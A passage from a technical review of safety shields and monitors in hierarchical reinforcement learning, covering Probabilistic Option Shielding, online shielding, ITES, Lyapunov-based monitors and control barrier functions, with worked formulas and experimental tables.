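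Their proof uses a small example. A robot enters the left or right corridor with equal probability, and each corridor has a safe path and a shortcut that always causes a crash. The probability of a crash must be at most 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is on the left and chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the shortcut interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but allowing it in both corridors also allows the policy that always crashes.

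Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield is computed as if the robot would have made the safest choices in the situations that did not occur, so it never blocks a safe policy but may let the risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield is computed as if the robot would have made the worst choices, so it always keeps the risk within the limit. In experiments, it allowed the same actions as a shield that accepts no avoidable risk. A shield between these two could permanently allow the shortcut on the left and block it on the right. This shield keeps the risk within the limit, and allowing any more policies would let the risk exceed it. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, adding choices from earlier runs whenever the total risk stays within the limit.

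### Looking ahead from the current state

Computing a shield for every possible state takes a long time and a lot of memory. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute risks only for situations that may arise soon. Their agent moves through a network of corridors and makes decisions only at corners and junctions. Each command is a fixed route to another junction. While the agent follows one command, the shield checks the commands available at the next junction.

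The method checks the route itself, because its model includes every move that the agent and its opponents make along the corridors. The opponents choose their routes at random, with probabilities that the designer supplies. The shield's analysis accounts for every position the opponents could occupy when the agent reaches the junction, then covers another h steps. If an opponent makes a decision in the meantime, the shield can update the risks.

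Let val(o) be the risk of command o and best the lowest risk among the available commands. The shield allows o if

δ · val(o) ≤ best,

where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a command may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest command always passes, so the agent never runs out of choices, as it could with a fixed threshold.

This relative test can be strict in easy situations and lenient in dangerous ones. If one command has no risk, the shield blocks every command with any risk, even one in a million, unless δ is 0. If the safest command has a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows commands with up to a 60% risk. Setting δ to 1 would restrict the agent to the safest commands, but the shield would still allow the one with a 30% risk.

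Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake in which each player has to collect five apples. With h = 15, the shielded agent never lost through a collision, and after training it won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for an unshielded agent.

In 200 measurements, the online shield always finished within a second when it looked up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps, the slowest calculation took about 3 seconds. A shield for a similar game, computed in advance with a horizon of 10 steps, took about 6 hours. The online shield's computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, so looking much further ahead is practical only if each command takes long enough for the calculation to finish.

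The snake follows its corridor exactly, so the only uncertainty comes from the other player. With a trained worker, the shield's model would also have to include the worker's policy.

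## Learning the probability that an option finishes safely

A shield over options needs a model of what each worker does, which may not be available when the worker is a trained neural network. The alternative is to run the options many times and learn how often each one finishes safely. In Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), Ascari and colleagues estimate the probability of finishing safely for every state and option, and use the estimates to make the manager choose risky options less often.

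### Scoring a whole option

The designer still has to supply rules for judging single actions. In POS, these rules come from a probabilistic logic shield, a method that Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. The shield is a short program that combines logical rules with probabilities. One rule might be that moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe. If a sensor gives a 10% chance that a pedestrian is in the next cell, the program calculates that moving there is safe with probability 0.9. The program needs no model of how the environment changes, but it evaluates only one step ahead.

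POS combines these one-step probabilities into a score for the whole option:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ product of P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) for t = 0, …, T − 1 ],

where T is the number of steps the option lasts, and E averages over all the routes the worker may take from s. Suppose an option has only one route, with three steps that are safe with probability 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99. Its score is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.882. Averaging the three steps would give 0.96 and hide most of the risk.

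Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities is correct only if the risks at different steps are independent once the route is known. If a single faulty sensor causes a 10% risk at each of three steps, so that either all three are safe or none is, the true score is 0.9, but multiplying gives 0.729.

On the small grid, entering the hazard has a one-step safety of 0 and every other move has 1. A worker therefore scores 0 if it always takes the straight route to (5,2), 1 if it always takes the detour, and 0.5 if it takes each route half the time. If the one-step rules are right, a score of 1 means that every route the worker takes with non-zero probability is safe, so the option passes the every-route check. A lower score means that the option fails the check, and the difference from 1 is the probability that the worker takes an unsafe route.

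### Calculating the score backwards

The score also obeys a recursion. Let s′ be the state after the first action and β(s′) the probability that the option stops there. Then

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ].

If the option stops at s′, its score is the safety of the action just taken. If it continues, the formula multiplies that action's safety by the score of the rest of the option. In the three-step example, the last step scores 0.99, the last two score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, and all three score 0.99 × 0.891 = 0.882.

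The score appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer can start with a guess for every state and apply the formula repeatedly. Starting from 0.5 everywhere, the three-step option gives:

| Round | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.891 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.99 |

Ascari and colleagues prove that this works if no run of the option lasts more than a fixed number of steps, N. The equation then has exactly one solution, and the calculation reaches it within N rounds from any guess between 0 and 1. After k rounds, the original guess affects the result only through runs that last more than k steps. The proof shows that the results from two different guesses then differ by at most the guesses' original difference times the probability of such a run. That probability is zero after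 N rounds.

If an option can run forever, the equation may have many solutions. For example, when a worker stands still in a safe cell and its option never stops, each step has a safety of 1, so the recursion reduces to "score = score", which any number satisfies. A designer can rule this out by giving every option a maximum duration.

### Learning the score from experience

Applying the recursion exactly requires the probabilities of all the possible next states, which POS does not have. It uses temporal-difference learning instead, which updates an estimate after each observed step by comparing it with the estimate for the next state. The component that holds the estimates is a safety critic, either a table or a neural network. When the worker takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the critic computes a target

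y = P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe | s′, o) ),

where P̂ is its current estimate, and then moves the estimate for s part of the way towards y:

P̂(safe | s, o) ← P̂(safe | s, o) + α · ( y − P̂(safe | s, o) ).

For example, suppose the estimate for s is 0.5, the action was safe with probability 0.9, and the option continues from a state with an estimate of 0.8. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a step size α of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.522. Estimates that start between 0 and 1 stay in that range.

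These updates use data from the worker's actual routes, so they capture its behaviour without anyone having to describe it. The score depends on the worker but not on how the manager chooses between options. Data collected under any manager can therefore train the critic before the manager's own training begins, but the score goes out of date if the worker changes.

SQRL, an earlier method that Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2020, also learns a safety critic, but for single actions. It assumes that an unsafe event ends the episode. Ascari and colleagues object that a car that bumps into another can usually keep driving. The product in POS handles this case because one step with a safety of 0 reduces the whole route's score to 0, even if the worker keeps going.

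The convergence theorem applies to the exact calculation and does not bound the error of a neural network trained on a finite number of runs.

### What reweighting does to a risky option

POS multiplies the manager's probability for each option by the option's score, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same rule, applied to single actions, as making unsafe ones "less likely". The size of the reduction depends on the alternatives.

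Suppose the manager is equally likely to choose the option that scores 0.882 and another that scores 0.98. After reweighting, the probability of the riskier option is

0.882 / (0.882 + 0.98) ≈ 0.47.

One option has an 11.8% risk of a violation and the other has a 2% risk, yet the manager still picks the riskier one 47% of the time. The overall chance of a violation therefore falls only from 6.9% to 6.6%. A mask with a 5% risk limit would remove the riskier option and lower the chance to 2%.

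The reason is that the rule compares probabilities of safety, and 0.882 and 0.98 are close even though the risks are not. If p is the score of an option that the manager picks at random, the probability of a safe choice after reweighting is

average of p + (variance of p) / (average of p).

Reweighting helps in proportion to how widely the scores vary. It works well when some options are almost certain to finish safely and others are almost certain to fail, but it does little when the risks differ but are all small, as is usual in a system that already works fairly well.

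Training can also cancel the effect of reweighting. If the riskier option earns more reward, the manager may learn to propose it 99% of the time, and reweighting then lowers this to just 98.9%. Only a score of exactly 0 removes an option however often the manager proposes it.

Unlike blocking, reweighting allows learning to continue about options with poor scores. Suppose the critic wrongly gives a safe option a score of 0.3 early in training. A mask would block it, so no new runs would correct the mistake. With reweighting, if the only alternative scores 0.98 and the manager otherwise gives both the same probability, it still chooses the safe option 23% of the time. Small errors in the scores also cause only small changes in behaviour, whereas with a mask, a small error can block or unblock an option by moving its score across the threshold. Reweighting also always leaves the manager an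 option to choose, unless every score is 0.

These are advantages for training in a simulator, where a violation does little harm. On a real machine, the extra data would come from runs with a substantial chance of an accident.

### Full credit for stopping in a trap

The bracketed term in the recursion equals 1 whenever the option stops at s′, whatever kind of state s′ is. An option therefore counts as finishing safely even if it stops in a state where harm is unavoidable.

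On the small grid, a worker that enters the sloping cell (2,2) moves into the hazard on its next step whatever it does. An option that moves from (1,2) to (2,2) and stops there still scores 1 × 1 = 1, because the score doesn't count what happens after the option stops. If the same option lasted one step longer, it would score 0. Similarly, a robot that reaches its subgoal too fast to stop before a wall gets full credit.

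The safety proof for a whole run rules this out by requiring every command to end in K, the set of states from which the system can always continue safely. A version of the score could do something similar by replacing the automatic credit with V(s′), the best score of any option available in s′:

The probability that option o finishes safely from state s can be written recursively as P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) · V(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ], where the expectation is over the option's action a and the next state s′. P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe, β(s′) is the probability that the option terminates in s′, and V(s′) is the safety value of s′ if it does. If the option continues, the same recursion applies from s′.

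In the trap, V is 0, so the option leading there also scores 0. The critic could learn this score from the same runs. But the score would cover an unlimited sequence of options, so it would need a time limit, as the multi-step risks in probabilistic shields do. The guarantee of convergence within N steps would no longer apply directly, because it relies on each option ending.

To evaluate a sequence of options before starting it, a planner also has to know the state in which each option ends. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a suitable model, which gives the joint probability of an option's final state and duration. The POS score averages over both, so the planner cannot recover either from it.

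Small risks add up even when no option ends in a trap. If the manager issues 20 options in a row and each finishes safely with probability 0.98, the whole mission is safe with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About one mission in three therefore includes a violation, even though every option had a good score.

### Tests on two city maps

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. A coin flip at the start of each episode decides whether it is school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest path. At each step the agent observes its position and whether it is school time. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time.

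The four options take the agent left, right, up or down to the next junction. Their workers are fixed routines rather than trained policies. The one-step rules are correct and the sensors have no noise.

The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that is always off limits. The zone lies between the start and the goal and extends from column 14 to the right-hand edge, so any safe path has to go around its left end. That takes at least 78 moves, compared with 40 for the direct path.

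The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells, three pedestrians and no military zone. At each step, there is a 30% chance that the agent repeats its previous move instead of making the one it selected, so it may fail to turn away from a pedestrian directly in front of it. A one-step shield checks the selected move and can't account for this risk in advance.

All the methods used PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, and each ran for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. The five baselines were:

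- PPO choosing single actions, without a shield
- PPO choosing single actions, with the one-step shield
- PPO choosing options, without any safety mechanism
- PPO choosing options, with a penalty in the reward for each violation
- PPO choosing options, with a limit on expected violations that the algorithm enforces by adjusting a penalty during training (a Lagrangian method)

POS ran in two versions. One trained its critic in advance, and the other trained it online, alongside the manager. Compared with the baselines that learned the task, they reduced violations during training as follows:

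| Map | Baseline | Pretrained critic | Online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | nearly all | 87% |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian | nearly all | 83% |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrangian | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic | Options, reward penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic | Single actions, one-step shield | 98% | 75% |

POS also quickly learned an optimal policy on both maps. On the Large Map, the other three baselines had few violations but did not learn to reach the goal. The version with a reward penalty earned no reward at any of the six penalties Ascari and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1.

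The Lagrangian baseline had about 773 violations on the Large Map and 77 on the Stochastic Map in the runs used to tune it. If the main runs were similar, the percentages mean that the online critic still allowed roughly 130 and 15. Some of these are unavoidable, because the critic can lower a dangerous option's score only after that option has failed. A pretrained critic needs such failures too, but they happen during data collection, before the manager's training starts.

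The near-perfect result on the Large Map is partly due to the map itself. With exact sensors, every one-step safety value is 0 or 1. As long as the pedestrians stay in place, nothing random happens during an option on this map, so each option's true score is also 0 or 1. Reweighting with an accurate critic then has the same effect as masking. The two methods differ most when the choice is between options with scores such as 0.88 and 0.98, which can happen only on the Stochastic Map.

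The comparison with the one-step shield does not show how much of POS's gain comes from looking further ahead, because choosing among four ready-made options also makes the task easier to learn. A one-step shield acting inside the same options would separate the two effects, but the baselines did not include one.

### Planning with success probabilities

The score in POS has no error bound and covers only one option at a time. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange et al., 2025; first titled *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*) addresses both problems for environments made of rooms and doors. The designer supplies a map of the rooms and a simulator of what happens inside them, and trains one worker for each exit of each room.

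The planner, here the manager, then works with a much smaller decision process. Its states record which room the agent has entered and through which door, and its commands are the exits. In this process, the agent reaches the chosen exit with the worker's estimated probability of success, and otherwise the mission fails. The size of the process depends on the number of doors, not on how complicated the rooms are.

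The planner multiplies the success probabilities along a route, so it would prefer three rooms at 0.9 each (0.729) to two rooms at 0.85 each (0.7225). Multiplying also at least partly corrects the full credit for stopping. If a door leads into a position from which every worker fails, the next factor is 0, and so is the value of the whole route.

The planner multiplies discounted values. An exit after i steps counts as γⁱ, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments, so a slow worker has a lower value than a fast one. Discounted values can still be multiplied across rooms, because three steps in one room and three in the next give γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶. But they mix speed with safety, so a worker that always leaves safely after 69 steps has a value of about 0.5, the same as one that leaves immediately in half of its runs and crashes in the other half. A filter that has to limit risk would need the undiscounted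 probability of a safe exit.

### When the right command depends on the door

Delgrange and colleagues give an example of a room that the agent must cross to reach a target, where the planner can't choose correctly without knowing which room the agent came from. If the agent came from the first neighbouring room, the planner must choose "up", because the worker for "right" would take the agent from that door into a bad state. If it came from the second, the planner must choose "right". An earlier version of the example has three entrances, each of which requires a different command.

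A filter therefore has to base its approval on both the command and the state in which the worker receives it, so a single list of approved exits for each room isn't enough. "Right" is safe from one door and fatal from the other. If the agent uses both doors equally often, the average success rate is 50%, which is wrong for both. A room with four doors needs up to 16 success probabilities instead of four.

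Delgrange and colleagues prove that, once the workers are fixed, a planner that remembers only the last door can do as well as any other. The theorem assumes that this door alone determines the probabilities of the starting positions in the next room, including those of any moving opponents. Their model therefore treats the agent's arrival the same way whether or not an opponent chased it through the door, although the real danger is greater if one did.

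POS can have a similar problem. Its score depends on the state, so it can distinguish two arrivals only if the critic's inputs differ between them. On the Stochastic Map, those inputs are only the agent's position and whether it is school time, but inertia depends on the previous move. For example, if there is a pedestrian in the cell above a junction, an agent that arrives moving up and chooses "left" has a 30% chance of continuing into the pedestrian, while one that arrives moving left has none. If the two arrivals are equally common, the critic learns a score of 0.85 for "left", which is too high for the first agent and too low for the second. The average also changes with how often each arrival occurs, so in this case the score does depend on the manager. Adding the previous move to the critic's inputs would fix both problems.

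### How close the learned model is to the room

To estimate a worker's success, Delgrange and colleagues train an abstract model of the room together with the worker. A neural network assigns each detailed state to one of finitely many abstract states, and the model gives the probabilities of moving between them. The worker sees only the abstract state, so the same policy runs in both the room and the model. A computer can calculate the policy's value in the model exactly. The method assumes that the abstraction never confuses bad states or exits with other states, so the remaining errors are in the probabilities of reaching a bad state or an exit.

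The transition loss L measures these errors. For each state and action, it compares the real and predicted probabilities of the next abstract state, using half the sum of the absolute differences. If the real chance of a collision is 10% and the model predicts 5%, with no collision as the only alternative, the difference is 0.05. L is the average over the states that the worker visits. The average error in the worker's value is then at most

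γL / (1 − γ).

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate the loss L by simulation. At each step, they record the probability that the model gave to the transition that happened, then subtract the average of these probabilities from 1. With about 15,000 transitions, there is at least a 95% chance that the true loss is no more than 0.01 above the estimate. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

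In the experiments, the estimates of the loss ranged from 0.32 to 0.78. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the loss by 99, so even the lowest estimate allows an error of about 32 in a value that can't exceed 1. The margin of 0.01 alone contributes 0.99, which would make the bound nearly useless. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the true loss would have to be about 0.001 or less.

The estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the method counts real randomness as error. If an opponent turns left or right with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, the true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5. Overestimating the loss keeps the bound valid but makes it very loose in rooms with unpredictable opponents.

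A further difficulty is that the workers train with starting positions spread evenly over the possible entrances, while in use the planner determines which doors the agent comes through. The worker may then spend its time in states that were rare in training, where the model may be poor. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the bounds carry over to the whole building if two conditions hold:

- Training covers every state that the agent may visit in use.
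- A second learned model predicts the starting positions behind each door, and its error enters the bound too.

The bound for the building also multiplies the rooms' losses by a constant. In the full proof, this constant includes the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 2 and 20 states, this factor is about a million. The theorem shows that training the rooms separately is sound, because the predictions become exact as all the losses approach zero, but it gives no useful bound for losses like those in the experiments.

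### Predicted and observed success

The case studies used a grid world with rooms of 20 × 20 cells and an eight-room map in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only images and a few readings such as its speed and health. Opponents moved between the rooms, and some chased the agent. Delgrange and colleagues trained only four workers for each environment, one per direction, and reused them in every room. They kept the same workers when they enlarged the grid world or added opponents.

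The table shows the results over 30 runs per row. The success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal. The last two columns are both discounted, so they are the ones to compare with each other:

| Environment | Lives | Opponents | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 1 | 11 | 54.7% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 3 | 11 | 70.0% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
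| Grid, 25 rooms | 3 | 23 | 49.3% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 5 | 23 | 56.7% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 7 | 47 | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 8 | 89.3% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 14 | 78.0% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | – | 20 | 39.3% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom the predictions were good, even with more opponents than in training. In the grid world they were too high in every row, by a factor of nearly 2 in the first and more than 40 in the second. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations because they mostly lie between the observed value and the success rate. This is a weak test, since the success rate ignores the discount. The measured losses were lower in Doom for three of the four directions, so the loss seems to indicate which model to trust more, even though the bound is too loose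 to use.

The hierarchy made the task learnable, whereas a single policy trained on the whole nine-room grid struggled to reach the goal even with three lives and extra rewards. The success rates are still far below what a safety constraint would require, and they include some runs in which the agent was harmed. In the grid world, an agent loses a life when it touches an opponent, so one with three lives can collide twice and still reach the goal. In the only setting with one life, the agent failed in 45% of runs.

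The planner picks the route with the highest predicted value, however low that value is. A designer could add a threshold and refuse any mission below it, but the threshold would be only as reliable as the predictions. In the nine-room grid with three lives, a mission whose observed value was 0.01 would have passed a threshold of 0.4.

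## Checking commands, guarding the worker, or both

The planner in the previous section can choose the exit with the best odds, but it can't stop a worker that is about to hit something on the way there. A guard on the worker can stop it because the guard acts at every step. Several research groups have built systems with safety measures at both levels, and some have removed the measures at one level to see how much they contributed.

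### Training both levels to avoid hazards

ITES, by Gorbov and colleagues, builds on HRAC, which trains the manager to choose subgoals the worker can reach in time. ITES adds safety terms to the training of both levels.

For the manager, a neural network called the cost model estimates C(g, s), the probability that subgoal g is safe, from the agent's observation in state s. The manager's training loss falls as C rises, so the manager learns to prefer subgoals well inside the safe area, which works like a soft endpoint check.

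Gorbov and colleagues found that scoring subgoals was not enough. The manager could learn to choose safe places that the worker could not easily reach, such as a spot behind an obstacle. They therefore added a cost critic, Q_c(s, g), which estimates the discounted number of bad steps from now until the end of the episode if the manager issues g. The manager's loss became

L = −Q(s, g) + η · (adjacency penalty) − β · C(g, s) + λ · Q_c(s, g),

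where Q is the expected return and the adjacency penalty comes from HRAC. The weight λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. The critic learns from the cost that builds up during each command, so it covers the states between decision points. In this it resembles the option-safety critic in POS, but it counts bad steps instead of estimating the chance of having none.

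For the worker, ITES trains a world model, a set of eight networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. During training, the worker takes n imagined steps towards its subgoal, with n drawn at random between 1 and k − 1, and the cost model scores the state it reaches. Because n is random, the worker in effect learns to reduce the average danger along its route. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the danger over all the imagined states, but this made training less stable and the results less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and to prediction errors that build up over long rollouts.

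As with the scores in POS, an average can stay high despite a single violation. Commands in the ITES mazes last 20 steps, so n has 19 possible values. A worker that enters a bad state on one of those steps and is perfectly safe on the other 18 still averages 18/19, or about 0.95.

The safety terms in ITES shape what its two policies learn, but the published algorithm has no step that blocks an unsafe subgoal or action, so it is not a filter either.

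### What ITES achieved

In SafeAntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze for up to 500 steps, and each step too close to a wall costs 1. In SafePusher, a robot arm has 100 steps to push an object to a target, and each step that the object spends in a hazardous area costs 1. The table compares ITES with the single-level method that succeeded most often on each task, averaged over five random seeds:

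| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Best baseline's success | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 5% | 154 |
| SafePusher | 25 | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 5% | 54.7 |

Several other baselines stayed within the limit but never succeeded. In the C-shaped maze, this was mainly because the robot stood still.

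These limits allow some violations, and some allow many. In the W-shaped maze, ITES met its limit while spending 183 steps per episode too close to a wall, more than a third of the maximum episode length. It would fail on all three tasks under a hard constraint, which allows no violations.

The spread of ITES's costs in the C-shaped maze suggests that it didn't meet its budget on every seed, although Gorbov and colleagues write that it did. Costs can't be negative, and five values between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 have a standard deviation of at most about 14. If the reported 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five seeds, at least one of them exceeded the limit of 25.

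The cost model also takes time to train. After 30,000 random warm-up steps in the C-shaped maze, it detected only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 training steps to become reliable. A real robot would be poorly protected until then.

### Removing one level at a time

To test whether safety terms at one level are enough, Gorbov and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ITES in the C-shaped maze, one with the terms only for the manager and the other only for the worker.

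Safety terms for the manager reduced the cost substantially. Adding the worker's terms reduced it further and made it vary less. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the manager-only version's higher variance to violations on the way to safe subgoals. This is direct evidence that checking a subgoal does not make the path to it safe.

However, the evidence is thin because the results appear only as plots, without numerical effect sizes, and each version has five seeds. With that many seeds, if costs are normally distributed, two equally variable methods would show standard deviations that differ by at least a factor of two in about one comparison in five.

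A further test removed the manager. On a simple navigation task, a single policy trained with imagined rollouts had a much higher cost than ITES. Its rollouts were limited to 10 steps because the world model's predictions diverged over longer periods. ITES has the same limit, but its manager places subgoals about 10 steps away, so the worker's imagined rollouts can cover nearly all the steps to each subgoal.

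### Keeping the worker close to a safe plan

HiSaRL, the system with the sweeping robot and the cats, addresses the same gap for a planned path. Xiong and colleagues write that "a safe plan cannot guarantee safety at runtime".

Their remedy is the Lyapunov function V described earlier, which should keep the robot inside a region around its subgoal. For example, if V is the distance to the subgoal, a robot that starts 40 centimetres away and gets closer at every step can't hit an obstacle 50 centimetres from the subgoal, whatever route it takes. The same reasoning applies to a learned V, which can have a more complicated shape.

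The regions of neighbouring subgoals overlap, so that the robot can pass from one to the next. At every step, a runtime shield then chooses the worker's subgoal:

- If the robot is in the region around the last subgoal or the next one, it heads for the next subgoal.
- If it has just left the last region without entering the next, it heads back to the last subgoal.
- In any other case, it heads for the next subgoal.

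The shield steers the robot by changing the worker's command, so it needs no separate recovery controller. This differs from call-and-return, in which the worker keeps each command until that command terminates.

In the published algorithm, the order to turn back applies only on the first step outside both regions. If that step doesn't bring the robot back, the third rule sends it forwards again. The sweeping robot's actions directly set how far it moves, so it can reverse at once, but a heavier robot with momentum might need several steps to turn round.

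Xiong and colleagues trained five versions of V and tested each on 200,000 recorded steps. The average failure rate was 0.07%, and the 0.3% rate mentioned earlier came from the worst version. At the average rate, a mission of 1,000 steps would contain about 0.7 failures. A failure means that the region may not hold the robot at that moment, not that the robot has collided with something.

Xiong and colleagues also used adversarial noise to try to push the robot off its path, in a setting where it would hit a cat if it strayed more than 30 centimetres. When they disturbed only the worker's observations, the robot stayed within 15 centimetres of the path. When they also disturbed the inputs to V, the first collision occurred with 4 centimetres of noise on 60% of steps. The shield is therefore fairly robust, but it depends on accurate inputs to V. The researchers state that the learned function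 offers no verifiable guarantee, since they assume no knowledge of the robot's equations.

### Collisions on collision-free paths

A follow-up, *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022), measures how well a collision-free path keeps a robot safe without such a monitor. A planner draws the path across a map with up to 128 hazardous zones, and a trained worker follows it. The monitor considers several points along the path at every step. For each one, it calculates a circle that should contain the robot until it arrives, and it picks the point with the largest circle that touches no hazard.

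The comparison worker learned with a penalty for entering hazards and followed paths from the same planner, but without a monitor. Each robot made 100 runs, and a run ended as soon as the robot entered a hazard. On the hardest maps, the results were:

| Robot | Entered a hazard, no monitor | Entered a hazard, monitor | Reached goal, no monitor | Reached goal, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot | 83% | 3% | 15% | 97% |
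| Point robot | 45% | 6% | 9% | 94% |
| Car | 98% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Quadruped | 44% | 8% | 10% | 92% |

All the planned paths were safe, yet the unmonitored robots entered a hazard in 44–98% of runs. This is much stronger evidence than the ITES ablation provides that safe commands alone may not be enough. The comparison is imperfect because the two workers also learned differently. The monitored worker trained on an empty map, together with its Lyapunov function.

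Following safe commands can even make a worker less safe. On the same maps, a quadruped trained to limit its violations entered a hazard in 9% of runs when it navigated alone and in 59% when it followed the planner's path. It never reached the goal in either case. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the path leads robots to visit more places, which exposes them to more hazards.

The monitor makes most robots slower. The quadruped took an average of 881 steps to reach the goal with the monitor and 505 without it, because the robot moves cautiously in narrow gaps. The car was slightly faster with the monitor, but its figure without the monitor comes from only two successful runs.

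The monitored robots still entered a hazard in 2–8% of runs, which is a high rate for a collision constraint. The learned functions violated their conditions on 0.3–3% of sampled steps, which may explain some of these failures.

### Barriers that limit each action

If the designer knows the worker's equations of motion, a control barrier function can guard each action directly. Let b(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, that is zero or positive in safe states. The guard allows only actions that satisfy

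db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. For example, let α(b) equal b, measured in metres per second. A robot 4 metres from the wall may approach at up to 4 metres per second, a robot 1 metre away at up to 1, and a robot at the wall may not approach at all. This version assumes that the robot sets its speed directly. For a vehicle that controls only its acceleration, a higher-order version also limits how fast the approach speed can change.

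*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2025) uses barrier functions to constrain the workers under a manager that coordinates up to 40 simulated vehicles. The manager chooses an option for each vehicle. At every step, the vehicle's worker solves a small optimization problem to find the action that minimizes its objective while satisfying a barrier condition for each nearby vehicle and road edge. Learning adjusts the objective and how fast each safety margin may shrink, but it does not remove the conditions.

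Their theorem states that if all the margins start at zero or above and every action satisfies the barrier conditions, the vehicles stay safe. The manager doesn't appear in the argument, so the guarantee holds whichever options it chooses. In exchange, the method needs three things:

- The equations must match the real vehicle, or the barriers need an extra margin for error.
- A new constraint must already hold when it first applies. A vehicle that appears too close to avoid breaks this condition.
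- At every step, at least one action must satisfy all the barriers at once.

The proof assumes that the third requirement holds, but barriers can conflict. One may require a car to brake while another, for the vehicle behind it, requires the car to keep going.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their system on five road layouts and then changed one part at a time. The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destination. In the third column, the manager picked options at random. In the fourth, the worker ignored the road-edge barriers at random half the time. In the last, a conventional controller without barriers replaced the worker:

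| Layout | Full system | Random manager | Road-edge barriers dropped at random | No barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 91% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 60% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 55% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 92% | 0% |

Removing the barriers hurt performance far more than removing the trained manager, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the replacement controller may also be worse at ordinary driving. Removing only some of the barriers changes the worker less, and it lowered success by 7 to 44 percentage points.

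The trained manager matters too, especially where many vehicles have to share a narrow space. In the bottleneck, replacing it with a random manager cut success by 34 points, and the vehicles took roughly 2.5 times as long. Success rates don't separate crashes from other failures, such as vehicles getting stuck until time runs out, so some of the drop may come from slower progress rather than more crashes.

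Even the full system fell short of 100%, despite the theorem. The barriers use an approximate model of the vehicles, so the first requirement does not hold exactly in the simulator.

The small grid shows how a guard can preserve safety and still prevent progress. Suppose a guard blocks any move into the hazard at (3,2), and the manager issues (5,2) to a worker that always takes the straight route. The worker moves from (1,2) to (2,2) and stays there, trying to move right until the command ends. If the manager instead issues (1,3), (5,3) and (5,2) in turn, the worker reaches the goal and the guard never intervenes.

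### Building braking distance into the guard

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that solving an optimization problem at every step slows down training. In their system, a fixed controller turns the manager's subgoal into an action without accounting for obstacles, and a formula then corrects that action.

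The formula gives each constraint a slack variable μ, which measures the remaining safety margin. It corrects the action so that the true margin and μ always change together, and it limits how quickly μ can shrink as μ approaches zero. The effect is similar to that of a barrier function, but the calculation uses only matrix operations.

The required distance from an obstacle is

safety radius + d₀ + v² / (2a),

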